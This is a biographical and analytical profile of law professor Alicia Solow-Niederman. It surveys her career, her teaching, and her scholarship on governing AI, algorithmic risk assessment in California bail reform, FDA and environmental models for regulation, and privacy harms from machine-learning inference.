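# Alicia Solow-Niederman: career and research on AI, privacy and regulation

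## Education, appointments and teaching

Alicia Solow-Niederman is an associate professor at the George Washington University Law School in Washington, DC, where she studies how law can govern artificial intelligence and the data it depends on. Her work bears on the difficulty of regulating AI when private companies have more money and technical expertise than the agencies that would supervise them, and when many of the relevant rules were written for other technologies.

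According to Solow-Niederman's CV, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, cited her article on privacy and inference in August 2022, when it was considering rules on commercial surveillance. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Ryan Calo cited the same article in testimony to Senate committees in 2023 and 2024. These citations are modest evidence of influence. The FTC document was an advance notice, which an agency uses to ask for comments before proposing any rule, and a citation in testimony shows only that the witness found the article useful.

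Four terms come up throughout her writing. Administrative law governs how government agencies make rules, enforce them and answer for their decisions. Information privacy law governs how organisations may collect, use and share data about people. Notice and choice is the US approach that treats a use of data as acceptable once a company has told a person about it and the person has agreed. An inference is a prediction about a person or group that a machine-learning system draws from data. Inference is a problem for notice and choice because a shopper who lets a store log her purchases may not know what the log can reveal. In August 2022, NPR quoted Solow-Niederman in a story about whether a rewards card could reveal a pregnancy.

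### Stanford, the Berkman Center and Harvard Law School

Solow-Niederman earned a BA with distinction in communication and political science at Stanford in 2011. She won the university's Sterling Award, which goes to the top 25 students in a graduating class, and a memorial prize in political science. In 2010 a Stanford student journal published her article on Twitter and the Iranian election protests. Dempsey (2023) reports in *Accelerating Academic Excellence* that she also spent time in Washington through a Stanford programme and worked on a Senate re-election campaign.

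From 2011 to 2014 she was a project manager at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, now the Berkman Klein Center. An undated notice from the centre, *Student Privacy Initiative Announces Three New Publications*, lists her as project manager of the Student Privacy Initiative. Urs Gasser, the centre's executive director, led the initiative, which looked at what happens to pupils' data when schools move their records and teaching tools to cloud services. She wrote reports on the subject with Gasser and the lawyer Leah Plunkett, and Harvard Law School's *Student Privacy and Cloud Computing in the K-12 Edtech Space* summarises one of them. She also co-wrote work at the centre on communication networks.

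The record doesn't show that Solow-Niederman worked on AI ethics during her years at the Berkman Center. Her CV gives a job title and dates for the center but mentions no AI work there, and it lists "AI Ethics and Governance" among her present teaching and research interests. The center's report on the 2011–2012 academic year described the launch of Internet Monitor, a project to track internet content controls around the world, which is not closely related to AI. The closest connection is in the student privacy team's account of an April 2013 workshop, which appears on the same blog page as the Berkman Center's *Privacy and Children's Data*. The team noted that new data analytics technologies raised questions about how existing legal frameworks should be interpreted or evolve. This privacy question resembles her later ones, but it would be a stretch to call it AI research.

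Gasser is the one real link between the centre and her AI work. In the author's note to *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, her article on AI and government agencies, Solow-Niederman (2020) thanks him "for conversations that inspired this research project". She doesn't date the conversations, which could have taken place at the centre or years afterwards. In the same note she says that she drafted the article during a later fellowship in Los Angeles.

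She earned a JD cum laude from Harvard in 2017. She won Dean's Scholar Prizes in three courses, including the seminar of the Cyberlaw Clinic, where students do legal work on technology for real clients. She also sat on the editorial board of the *Harvard Law Review* and ran its online section, the Forum. (Her title was Forum Chair according to her CV and Forum Editor according to the announcement of her first professorship.) She spent one summer in the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Policy and the next at the law firm Jenner & Block, which made her an offer, but she went into research instead. By then she had written an essay on data breaches, which won the *Yale Law Journal*'s student competition and was published in 2018.

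### From fellow to professor

Solow-Niederman began publishing on AI at the UCLA School of Law, where she was a fellow in the Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE) from 2017 to 2019. According to UCLA Law's *The Science of Solid Policy*, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the school $1.5 million to study the disruptive effects of AI on law and society. The grant paid for full-time fellowships in AI, law and policy, and Solow-Niederman held the first.

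Two UCLA professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, ran the project. At the outset, Parson spoke of "transformative AI" and of changes that nobody had yet fully imagined. Solow-Niederman wrote about more concrete subjects as a fellow. She published an article with Re in 2019 on the prospect of AI judges, and another with two other co-authors on the statistical tools that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She also drafted *Administering Artificial Intelligence* during the fellowship. In March 2019, UCLA Law launched a website for AI scholarship with eight pieces from a 2018 workshop called "AI in Strategic Context" (UCLA Law, 2019). She co-wrote the introduction to the collection with Parson, Re and Elana Zeide.

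In 2019 she left to spend a year as law clerk to Judge Rudolph Contreras of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, a trial court that hears many of the lawsuits against federal agencies. Law clerks are law graduates who work directly for a judge. They research the law, review the filings in a case, discuss the analysis with the judge and draft proposed opinions and orders, according to *Staff Attorneys and Law Clerks* from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The job has an obvious appeal for a future scholar of regulation, because clerks see firsthand how a court interprets statutes and agency rules. It also strengthens later applications to government, law firms and legal academia, according to Boston University's *Judicial Clerkship Program*.

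According to Harvard Law School's *How to Grow a Law Professor*, a brilliant student record and a clerkship with a prestigious appellate court could for many years be enough to win a professorship. Then hiring committees began to ask for published scholarship, which put practising lawyers at a disadvantage because they had no time to write any. Harvard created the Climenko Fellowship in 2004 to address this problem. Elena Kagan, then the dean and now a Supreme Court justice, set it up with money from the bequest of the lawyer Jesse Climenko.

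Fellows hold the post for two years, teach legal research and writing to first-year students, and spend the rest of their time writing articles. They try out early ideas on one another in a "half-baked ideas workshop", and faculty help them choose and improve the paper for their "job talk", which they present to schools that are considering hiring them. This paper can decide whether an application succeeds. When Harvard described the programme, about ten years after it began, it was choosing six or seven fellows a year from more than 120 applicants. Harvard Law School's *Apply for the Climenko Fellowship* still offers a two-year term, for 2027–2029, and still asks applicants for a detailed research plan.

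Solow-Niederman was a Climenko Fellow and Lecturer on Law from 2020 to 2022. She had clerked for a trial judge rather than an appellate one, but she arrived with two AI articles in print and a third about to appear, which by then were probably the stronger qualification. Fellowships have become close to standard for new law professors, at least in environmental law, the one field with a good count. *So You Want to Be an Environmental Law Professor*, a study of hiring from 2011 to 2022, found that 81 percent of new professors in the field had held a fellowship or a visiting post. The most common gap between law degree and first tenure-track job in that study was five years, the same as the gap between her Harvard degree and her first professorship.

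She was also hired at a good time. Law schools reported an average of 76 new tenure-track hires a year from 2014 to 2021 and 122 a year from 2022 to 2025, according to TaxProf Blog's *Prof. Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report (2025-2026)* (2026). The University of Iowa College of Law hired her as an associate professor from autumn 2022, and she stayed for one academic year. She had said that she looked forward to expanding the school's courses in technology and privacy.

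In August 2023 she moved to GW Law as one of ten new professors, in what Dempsey calls the school's largest faculty expansion in recent memory. "I don't want my work to sit on a dusty bookshelf," she told Dempsey, adding that she wanted to consider practical as well as theoretical consequences.

### Courses

Her teaching has moved in the same direction as her research, from a single seminar on technology to a regular course on AI. The list below comes from her CV.

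| School | Term | Course |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Fall 2018 | Disruptive Technology Seminar |
| Harvard | Fall 2020 to spring 2021 | Legal Research and Writing |
| Harvard | Fall 2021 to spring 2022 | Legal Research and Writing |
| Iowa | Fall 2022 | Tort Law |
| Iowa | Spring 2023 | Information Privacy Law |
| George Washington | Spring 2024 | Legislation and Regulation; Information Privacy Law |
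| George Washington | Fall 2024 | Information Privacy Law; AI Law and Policy |
| George Washington | Spring 2025 | Legislation and Regulation |
| George Washington | Fall 2025 | Information Privacy Law; AI Law and Policy |
| George Washington | Fall 2026 | Information Privacy Law; AI Law and Policy |
| George Washington | Spring 2027 (planned) | Frontiers and Flashpoints in Tech Law |

When Dempsey profiled her in December 2023, Solow-Niederman was developing a GW course on AI and the law, and AI Law and Policy first appeared on her schedule the following autumn. GW Law's catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy (6881)* (2025), describes an introduction to the technology, its history, its spread through different sectors and its effect on national and global security. Students also compare local, national and international approaches to regulation, and finish with a take-home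 examination or a research paper. This is the school's general description, and individual professors have considerable freedom in how they teach the course.

Many American law schools use the course Legislation and Regulation to introduce students to statutes, the work of agencies and administrative law. Few people teach it alongside both privacy and AI. This combination matches Solow-Niederman's research, much of which is about whether the ordinary tools of agencies and privacy statutes are adequate for dealing with AI.

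Solow-Niederman has twice given guest lectures in Danielle Keats Citron's privacy course at the University of Virginia. The Princeton POLARIS Lab's course on AI, law and public policy, *SPI 352/COS 352*, includes part of her inference article as optional reading.

### Advisory roles, public service and awards

Solow-Niederman has sat on the advisory board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington organisation that campaigns for privacy rights, since 2022. EPIC's *Alicia Solow-Niederman* confirms her membership. She has been a fellow of the Information Society Project, Yale Law School's centre for law and technology, since 2020. From 2021 to 2025 she worked with a Yale clinic on public-records requests about state governments' use of AI.

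Her formal connection with the Berkman Klein Center resumed in 2022, but sources disagree on her title. Her CV lists her as Faculty Associate, while GW Law's *Alicia Solow-Niederman* has "faculty affiliate". The centre uses both on a single page and a third title, "Visiting Scholar", in a notice of an article from May 2026. Faculty Associate is the best supported, because it appears in both her CV and a notice the centre posted in February 2024. "Visiting Scholar" could be a mistake or a change that her CV doesn't reflect.

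In 2025 she became an observer on a Uniform Law Commission committee on mental privacy, cognitive biometrics and neural data, which roughly means what devices can record or work out about a person's brain and state of mind. The commission drafts model statutes for US states to adopt. Observers can contribute expertise, but the commissioners decide on the text.

Her CV also lists a "Consultation with OpenAI on regulation of frontier models", the most capable AI systems of their time, in August 2023. The one-line entry doesn't give details of what she advised, whether OpenAI paid her or whether the company acted on her advice.

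Solow-Niederman spoke on a panel about AI and privacy at the Second Circuit's judicial conference in June 2024 and moderated a privacy panel at the Ninth Circuit's in July 2026. These conferences bring together federal judges and lawyers from a region. The Second Circuit includes New York, and the Ninth includes California. In August 2022, she took part in a US–China dialogue on AI governance held by Yale's Paul Tsai China Center. She was an area chair for the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a computing conference, after four years on its programme committee. GW Law appointed her to its AI policy committee the same year.

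In 2026, George Washington University gave Solow-Niederman an early career award for research. The same year, her article on how AI companies exploit the blurred line between privacy and copyright law received an honourable mention in the Association of American Law Schools' scholarly papers competition and a Privacy Papers for Policymakers award from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and AI. She had won the Forum's award once before, in 2024, for an essay on privacy enforcement.

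The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) announced seven winners for 2026 in January, listing all of them by title, and repeated the figure in *FPF Privacy Papers for Policymakers* (2026) after the March presentations. Solow-Niederman counts herself among six in her author's note to *AI and doctrinal collapse* (2026), her winning article, but the Forum's list supports seven. Forum staff and advisers chose the papers for their originality, writing and usefulness to policymakers. Solow-Niederman presented hers in an online session whose discussants included people from Salesforce, Anthropic and Grindr.

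## Research with network data, computer scientists and public records

While at the Berkman Center, Solow-Niederman worked on a large study of an online protest, a subject close to her student article on Twitter and Iran. The protest was over copyright legislation that began in September 2010, when Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch introduced a bill to help the Justice Department shut down websites that offered pirated music and films or counterfeit goods. The better-known later versions were the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA). Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the legislation. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia closed for a day in protest, several million people phoned or emailed Congress, and Congress backed down.

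*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) traced how the opposition had grown. Solow-Niederman was the fourth of the five authors. They used Media Cloud, an open-source tool for studying online media in bulk, to collect 9,757 stories from September 2010 to the end of January 2012. They mapped the links between sites, analysed the text, coded material by hand and held informal interviews. The links show which sites other writers were paying attention to, and the maps show how that attention shifted from one stage of the debate to the next.

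Earlier researchers had found that a few websites attract most of the links. Some concluded that although anyone could publish online, almost nobody would be heard. Yochai Benkler, the lead author, had already proposed that a small site could overcome this by getting noticed within its own community, after which larger sites would carry its point to a wider public. He called this an "attention backbone", and the team found one in the SOPA-PIPA debate. Small technology news sites, campaign groups and individuals did much of the scrutiny that people usually expect from the press. Traditional media amplified their work but weren't central to it. Interest also crossed party lines, from Tea Party groups to liberals.

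This is good evidence that the backbone can work, although the case was favourable. Benkler and colleagues acknowledged that the subject was unusually interesting to people with technical skills, and that the campaigners only had to block a bill, in a system with many opportunities to do so. Link maps also can't show why members of Congress changed their minds, since private lobbying leaves no hyperlinks. The journal version, *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (2015), used the same set of stories.

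In 2012 she also co-wrote a Berkman report with Jonathan Zittrain and two others on a workshop about mesh networks and public safety. In a mesh network, devices pass data directly to one another, so people may still be able to communicate when phone masts fail.

*Framing the Law & Policy Picture*, a 2014 paper on student privacy, was a snapshot of what the Berkman Klein Center calls a heated debate over cloud services in schools. The main federal law on student records dated from 1974, long before schools began storing them on outside companies' servers. In April 2014, after protests from parents, inBloom, a non-profit that stored pupils' data for school systems, had announced that it would close. A snapshot helps schools learn where the law stands, but it dates quickly and can't show whether any of the rules protect children.

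### Risk assessment in California

Solow-Niederman's most technical work is an article on bail that she wrote at UCLA with two computer scientists there, YooJung Choi and Guy Van den Broeck. Under money bail, defendants who can pay go home before trial, while many who cannot pay stay in jail. In August 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) to replace this system with one based partly on risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or to miss court. Most low-risk defendants would go home, and high-risk defendants would stay in custody until a judge considered their case. Local court rules would guide what happened to medium-risk defendants.

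Under SB 10, the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, would keep a list of approved tools, and each county's court would choose one from it. The act named the risk levels but gave no numerical cut-offs between them, so the council, a local court or the tool's developers would have to decide what score made a person "high risk".

Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck (2019) argued in *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* that this division of authority deserved as much care as the tool itself. Most research had asked whether a given tool was biased, which they considered an essential question but too narrow, because a statute also determines who can adjust a tool and for which population. They identified three technical problems that SB 10 could create: proxies, thresholding and Simpson's paradox.

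A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something that isn't. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the data only record arrests. In *Holding Algorithms Accountable*, a 2020 podcast from the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, Solow-Niederman pointed out how many human decisions are involved in using arrests as a proxy. Police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, which raises the arrest rate there. Somebody must also decide whether to count an arrest that never led to a charge, or one for conduct that is no longer a crime.

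Thresholding means turning a score into a category such as "high risk". Even if a tool is equally accurate everywhere, a single statewide threshold can produce very different errors in different counties. In an invented example, two counties have 1,000 defendants each. Police would rearrest 10 percent of low-risk defendants and 50 percent of high-risk defendants if courts released them. Courts release the low-risk group and detain the high-risk group.

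| Invented example | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants, all released | 800 | 400 |
| High-risk defendants, all detained | 200 | 600 |
| Would have no new arrest if released | 720 + 100 = 820 | 360 + 300 = 660 |
| Of these, number detained | 100 (12%) | 300 (45%) |
| Would have a new arrest if released | 80 + 100 = 180 | 40 + 300 = 340 |
| Of these, number released | 80 (44%) | 40 (12%) |

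A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble is almost four times as likely to be in jail in County B as in County A. County A makes the opposite mistake more often, releasing 44 percent of the people whom police would go on to rearrest. Both counties use the same tool and rule, and only the mix of defendants differs.

This isn't obviously unfair. A defender of the statewide rule could say that County B has more high-risk defendants, and that any two people with the same score get the same treatment. County B could raise its cut-off and detain fewer people needlessly, but then a defendant's freedom would depend on the county where they were arrested. Solow-Niederman and colleagues describe this as a tension between a single standard of fairness set from above and a tool that suits local conditions. Mathematics can't resolve this tension. Solow-Niederman said in the podcast that there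 are more than 21 statistical ways to measure fairness, and that people have been arguing about what is fair for thousands of years.

The example leaves out medium-risk defendants, missed court dates and supervision after release. It also assumes that the rearrest rates are known and are the same in both counties. In practice, nobody can observe whether a detained person would have been rearrested if released. If police patrol County B more heavily, that may account for some of its extra "risk".

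The example's biggest omission is the judge. Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used risk scores selectively, including to justify punitive decisions. Research generally suggests that these tools have had little overall effect on court decisions. Real differences between counties could therefore be smaller than in the example, or depend more on local judges' habits than on the cut-off.

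Simpson's paradox is a different problem, in which a pattern in a whole population can disappear or reverse when the population is split into parts. In a second invented example, 600 defendants would have no new arrest if released, and half are from group X and half from group Y. In one county, courts detain 10 of 100 people from group X (10 percent) and 40 of 200 from group Y (20 percent). In another, they detain 80 of 200 from group X (40 percent) and 50 of 100 from group Y (50 percent). Across the state, courts have wrongly detained 90 of 300 people from each group, or 30 percent, so a fairness test that compared only the state totals would miss that group Y fares worse in both counties.

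The details of SB 10 were in dispute well before the article appeared. In December 2018 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and six other organisations sent the Judicial Council comments on its draft rules for carrying out the act. In their comments, *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), they called for substantial changes to give the rules the best chance of being constitutionally defensible and achieving the aims of bail reform. Solow-Niederman and colleagues took a draft of their article to We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy, in April 2019.

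By then SB 10 was on hold because its opponents, led by the bail industry, had gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020 about 56 percent of voters rejected the act, which was on the ballot as Proposition 25, and money bail survived. Counties could still use risk assessment tools, but the statewide system that the article examined never took effect, so there are no results to test its argument against. The article gives good reasons to expect uneven errors from a statewide rule, but we can't know from it how large they would have been in California.

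### Algorithmic grey holes

SB 10 would have put rules around risk assessment, but rules don't necessarily constrain officials much. Lawyers sometimes call a situation in which officials face no legal limits a "legal black hole". The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus used "grey hole" for cases where limits exist but are so weak that officials can do more or less as they please. For instance, a prisoner might get a hearing without seeing the evidence. Dyzenhaus thought grey holes could be worse than black ones, because they make unchecked power look lawful.

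*Algorithmic Grey Holes* (Solow-Niederman, 2023), an essay for a University of Pennsylvania symposium on innovation and criminal justice, applies the term "grey hole" to algorithms. A risk score could create such a hole. A defendant may have every formal protection, including a lawyer, a hearing and a judge who is free to disregard the score. But if nobody in the courtroom knows how the tool produced the score, the lawyer can't explain what is wrong with it and the judge has little basis for rejecting it. An appeal court will then see that a judge held a hearing and used discretion, even though nobody tested the score.

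Something close to this happened in Wisconsin in 2016, when the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, at sentencing. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so the defendant, Eric Loomis, could check the answers that went into his score but not how the tool weighed them. The court required a written warning about the tool's limits and said that the score couldn't determine the sentence. Whether that is a grey hole depends on how much the warning changes judges' decisions. The concept helps identify the problem, but finding out how common it is would take information about which tools governments use and how they check them.

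### Public-records requests

Working with Yale's Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic, where her title was "Adviser and FOIA [Freedom of Information Act] Requester", Solow-Niederman requested public records on state governments' use of AI. The Berkman Klein Center mentions the requests but doesn't name the states or give results, and her publication list includes no report of what came back. In May 2022 she presented the paper "Federalism and the Automated State" at a privacy conference. It sounds related, but she lists no published article with that title.

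The clinic published results from Connecticut in January 2022. Solow-Niederman had joined the clinic in 2021, but it isn't clear whether she worked on that study. Students sent requests to the state's departments of children and families, education, and administrative services. According to CT Mirror, the students asked what algorithms the agencies used, what these cost, whether they worked and whether anyone reviewed them.

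They got incomplete answers. The education department had spent more than $650,000 on an algorithm for assigning pupils to schools in Hartford, according to CT News Junkie's *Shedding Light on Algorithms* (2023), but it refused requests for the source code or an explanation of how the system worked. The algorithm was a version of Gale–Shapley deferred acceptance, a method published in 1962. Each pupil applies to a first-choice school, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, and a full school can replace a pupil it has provisionally kept with a new applicant who has higher priority. This continues until no pupil has another application to make. The general method is public, but parents would also need to know how Hartford set the priorities and broke ties.

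Agencies have used the trade secrets exemption in Connecticut's law to withhold source code and supporting documents, according to Inside Investigator's *Government's Use of Algorithms Subject of New Report, Pending Legislation*. The clinic concluded that "existing disclosure requirements are insufficient to allow meaningful public oversight", as quoted in Fox News' *Advisory panel rules Connecticut needs to further regulate state-used AI*. In February 2023 the Connecticut advisory committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2023) recommended that the state give the public an explicit right to data about agencies' algorithms. It also called for checks before agencies adopt a system and regular independent audits afterwards.

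Requests like these are a good test of whether the public can find out what an agency is doing, but much weaker evidence about its algorithms. An agency that sends nothing may have no algorithm, have kept no records or be breaking the law, and a refusal to release source code doesn't show that the code is unfair.

Companies can resist disclosure too. The clinic represented Martha Rayner, who had sought records from New York's prison and parole department, in *Rayner v. NYS Dept. of Corr* (2023). Her opponents included equivant, the company behind COMPAS. The Supreme Court, Albany County, which is a trial court despite its name, decided the case.

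## Comparisons of ways to regulate AI and data

In her 2020 article *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, Solow-Niederman looked for guidance on regulating AI in two other technical fields that American agencies oversee, medicines and the environment. She concluded that neither offers a general model for AI, and that government should pay more attention to the data companies use to build it.

### Speed, private money and code as policy

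Solow-Niederman starts from three features of AI that strain administrative law: speed, complexity and unpredictability. Developers can change an algorithm much faster than an agency can usually write a rule. The algorithm may be so complicated that experts struggle to explain it. It may also follow its instructions exactly and still do something unwelcome. She compares this to Amelia Bedelia, the housekeeper in American children's books who takes orders literally. A cleaning robot told to tidy up as fast as possible, for example, might knock over everything in its path.

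Agencies regulate many other things that are fast-moving or complex, and Solow-Niederman doesn't claim that AI is different in kind. She considers it unusual because it combines these features with its "strategic context", meaning who develops AI and what they stand to gain. Private companies have most of the money and expertise. In her 2020 interview with the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, she mentioned that a national committee on AI had asked for $2 billion in funding for 2021, "just a pittance" next to private spending.

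In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues, including Solow-Niederman (2019), described how timing makes regulation harder. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to manage them well, but by the time the effects are clear, many people have an interest in leaving it alone. AI's boundaries are also so fuzzy that it is hard to define what an AI regulator would oversee.

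More public money wouldn't solve all of this, because some decisions that look technical also regulate how people behave. In the interview, Solow-Niederman described a fatal Uber crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car's software failed to recognise a pedestrian walking with a bike. Uber had disabled automatic braking to give passengers a smoother ride, trading safety for comfort on a public road. An agency making the same trade-off would normally have to propose it in public, take comments and be ready to defend it in court, while a company can decide internally. When companies make many decisions like this, the result is what she calls private governance, and she worries about the loss of democratic accountability at least as much as the accidents.

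### Drug approval as a model

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines through pre-market approval, which means a company may not sell a drug until the agency has found it safe and effective for a specified use. Solow-Niederman doubts that the FDA's methods would work for all algorithms, but she understands why people want an "FDA for algorithms". The agency handles difficult technical evidence and has to weigh the benefits of a new treatment against the danger of a bad one.

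Drugs take years to develop, so a long review is a smaller burden than it would be for software that a company could finish in months. A drug's composition also hardly changes after approval, whereas companies update algorithms all the time. They often need to, because a system trained on old data makes worse predictions as the world changes.

Solow-Niederman called the tension between approving an algorithm and keeping it properly updated "irreconcilable". Suppose a bank retrains its fraud detector every month and an agency takes six months to review each version. By the time a version is approved, the bank has six newer ones but may use only the approved one, which was not trained on the past six months of scams. If the agency exempts updates from review, the bank can soon be running a system that nobody has approved.

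An agency could approve limits on how an AI system may change instead of approving every version. Congress gave the FDA a power of this kind over medical devices in 2022. A manufacturer can now get a plan for future changes approved in advance and make those changes without a new application. This works best when the manufacturer can foresee what will need changing.

The best-known case for FDA-style regulation of algorithms is Andrew Tutt's article *An FDA for Algorithms*. In the passage that the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes, Tutt compares complex drugs to "black-box" algorithms and suggests that AI regulators could learn from the FDA's history of crises instead of repeating it. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell, whom the institute also quotes, would review only some code, much as the FDA is stricter with medicines than with nutritional supplements.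 Solow-Niederman objects to approval as a general solution, so her objection is weaker against a selective scheme like theirs.

The AI Now Institute didn't take a position on whether the US needs a new agency. Its most interesting argument is that drug companies learned and disclosed much more about their products once they had to produce evidence to sell them, while AI developers currently have little reason to do the same. A regulator also has the most power before a product goes on sale, when the company needs its approval. The FDA also checks whether a drug works, which AI policymakers often overlook because they focus on safety.

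The institute thought that FDA-style review would suit applications better than the general base models that developers build them on. An agency can test a tool for reading X-rays against its stated purpose, but it can't anticipate everything that might go wrong with a model used for thousands of purposes. This is close to Solow-Niederman's position, and the institute even wanted developers to document their training data. It also admitted that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition and that industry fees give companies leverage over the agency. It quoted two opponents of licensing, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who warned of "technological stagnation".

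Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026). In the US Congress, blocking powers are still proposals. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model ("Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", The Next Web, October 2026). Neither approach amounts to drug-style approval of every model and update, which fits Solow-Niederman's doubts about such a system. But the EU's powers show that governments can act against finished models without one.

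### Environmental law and the turn to data

Solow-Niederman finds environmental law the more promising comparison. An official who manages a river has to act without knowing exactly how the water, the wildlife and the people will affect one another. Environmental agencies have sometimes used collaborative governance, which means negotiating with companies as partners instead of just giving them orders. An AI regulator would face similar uncertainty and probably need the companies' help even more.

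Collaboration fails when the agency can't hold its partner to account. If a company knows far more than the agency does, it can make promises the agency can't check. Solow-Niederman said that experience in environmental law had already shown this danger, and that the US was "very far" from being able to make collaboration work for AI. She wanted the government to become a stronger partner first, not to handle everything itself.

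This is why she turned to data governance. Developers need data before they have a product, so rules about collecting and reusing data can bring in the public's views early. Such rules also don't require an agency to predict everything a system might do. She said in the interview that she preferred this to an aggressive approach that might miss the point, and admitted she didn't know the right overall solution.

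Her Uber example shows a gap in the approach, since no rule about training data would have stopped the company from disabling the brakes. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a broader target, the "AI system", which includes the institution that uses the software and the policy it carries out. The essay also raises her concern about private corporate bodies replacing public law. A regulator using this target could deal with the braking decision, but would have to study each use separately. Data rules seem to work better alongside rules on finished systems than in place of them. Solow-Niederman's wording allows for both, because she objects to dealing "only" with the consequences of outputs.

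### Voluntary standards and AI judges

Industry can adopt voluntary standards, which lawyers call soft law, without waiting for a legislature. Solow-Niederman said in 2020 that "we're drowning in soft law". A code of conduct for data scientists may mean little to the executives, lawyers and hardware engineers who also shape a product. Standards are easier to write for technical specifications than for fairness or privacy, where people disagree about the goal. She thought that standards could help change professional norms, such as those on scraping (copying data from websites in bulk), and that they might be necessary but weren't sufficient.

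In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (2023), she went further and challenged the idea that standards are neutral. Using examples from the EU, China and the US, she argued that the people who write standards make value choices under political and economic pressure. This creates a dilemma. A standard is useful partly because anyone can adopt it anywhere, but a country that notices the values built into it may not want to. Later events support her argument. The EU has taken part directly in working groups on AI standards, especially over fundamental rights, and the US government, in its AI Action Plan, treats standards as a way to promote "American values".

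Mueller and Yoo (2025) are more hopeful than Solow-Niederman about private governance through standards and describe its challenges as surmountable. Standards can be political and still useful. Two people who disagree about what makes a risk score fair could both benefit from a standard way to report its errors. Letting private bodies oversee AI companies is a bigger step. A California bill, SB 813, proposed certifying such bodies, but it had stalled in committee when The Dispatch wrote about it. This kind of oversight would be closer to the private governance that Solow-Niederman warned about, although the state would keep some control by certifying the bodies.

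Private firms may also come to shape how courts work. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Re and Solow-Niederman contrasted "equitable justice", in which a judge uses moral discretion in each case, with "codified justice", which favours standard rules. They predicted that AI would encourage codified justice because it is cheap and looks impartial, and that people would gradually come to value discretion less. They feared that law would become harder to understand, too dependent on data, alienating and disillusioning. They considered dividing the work between people and machines, or trying to program some discretion into the machines, but thought the most promising response was for government to help shape the market for AI justice. The law professor Michael Madison, reviewing the article in Jotwell, praised its clarity but found little in it "fully novel". He extended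 its argument to football, where video review could push referees to follow the letter of the rules rather than their traditional sense of what is fair. The article came before chatbots that can write individual reasons for a decision. These could make the shift to codified justice harder to notice by making it look more like equitable justice.

### The inference economy

Solow-Niederman returned to data in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022). One problem with notice and choice is that shoppers may not realise what their own purchases reveal. She argues that machine learning adds another, because it can use data about some people to make inferences about others who never supplied any, so a law built on individual control fails.

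Suppose 10,000 customers tell a shop whether they are pregnant, and 300 of them are. Of the 200 who bought a certain mix of lotion and vitamins, 120 are pregnant. If a new customer buys the same mix, the shop can estimate her chance of being pregnant at 60 percent, rather than 3 percent. She never told the shop whether she was pregnant, but it could make this estimate from what other customers disclosed. The pattern itself identifies nobody, so a law that protects only identifiable personal information may not cover it. If the shop treats all such customers as pregnant, it will also be wrong about 40 percent of them, who may get unwelcome advertisements or worse.

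Solow-Niederman's remedy is to look at the relationships among the organisations that collect data, the organisations that process it to draw inferences, and the people it affects. Clearview AI, a company that scraped millions of photos from sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn to build a facial-recognition service, illustrates these relationships.

Suppose Ana's friend posts a picture of her at a wedding to a photo site. The friend has accepted the site's terms, but Ana may not have an account. Clearview copies the picture, and its software turns her face into a string of numbers that will be similar for other pictures of her. Later the police upload a still from a security camera. The software finds the closest match and returns the wedding photo with a link to the page, where a caption gives Ana's name.

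Here the site is the collector and Clearview is the processor. Notice and choice covers the friend's dealings with the site, but Ana has no dealings with Clearview. She could ask the site to remove the photo, but that won't help if Clearview already has a copy. The software also learned to compare faces from other people's photos, so it will work on Ana again as soon as somebody posts another picture of her.

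Looking at all three parties suggests other places to intervene. Paul Ohm, a privacy scholar who reviewed a 2021 draft for Jotwell, picked out two ideas about the link between Facebook and Clearview. Facebook could have detected the scraping and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The FTC could also act against sites that claim to forbid scraping but don't stop it. A third idea, aimed at the processor's resources, is for regulators to look harder at mergers that give a company more "compute", the processing power needed to exploit large collections of data.

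Ohm called the two scraping proposals "genuinely novel, even counter-intuitive", partly because many scholars are wary of aggressive limits on scraping. The lawsuit idea now looks weaker because a federal appeals court found in 2022 that scraping public pages probably doesn't break the anti-hacking law. Requiring large platforms to guard their data more closely could also protect them from smaller rivals, which would conflict with Solow-Niederman's concern about concentrated private power.

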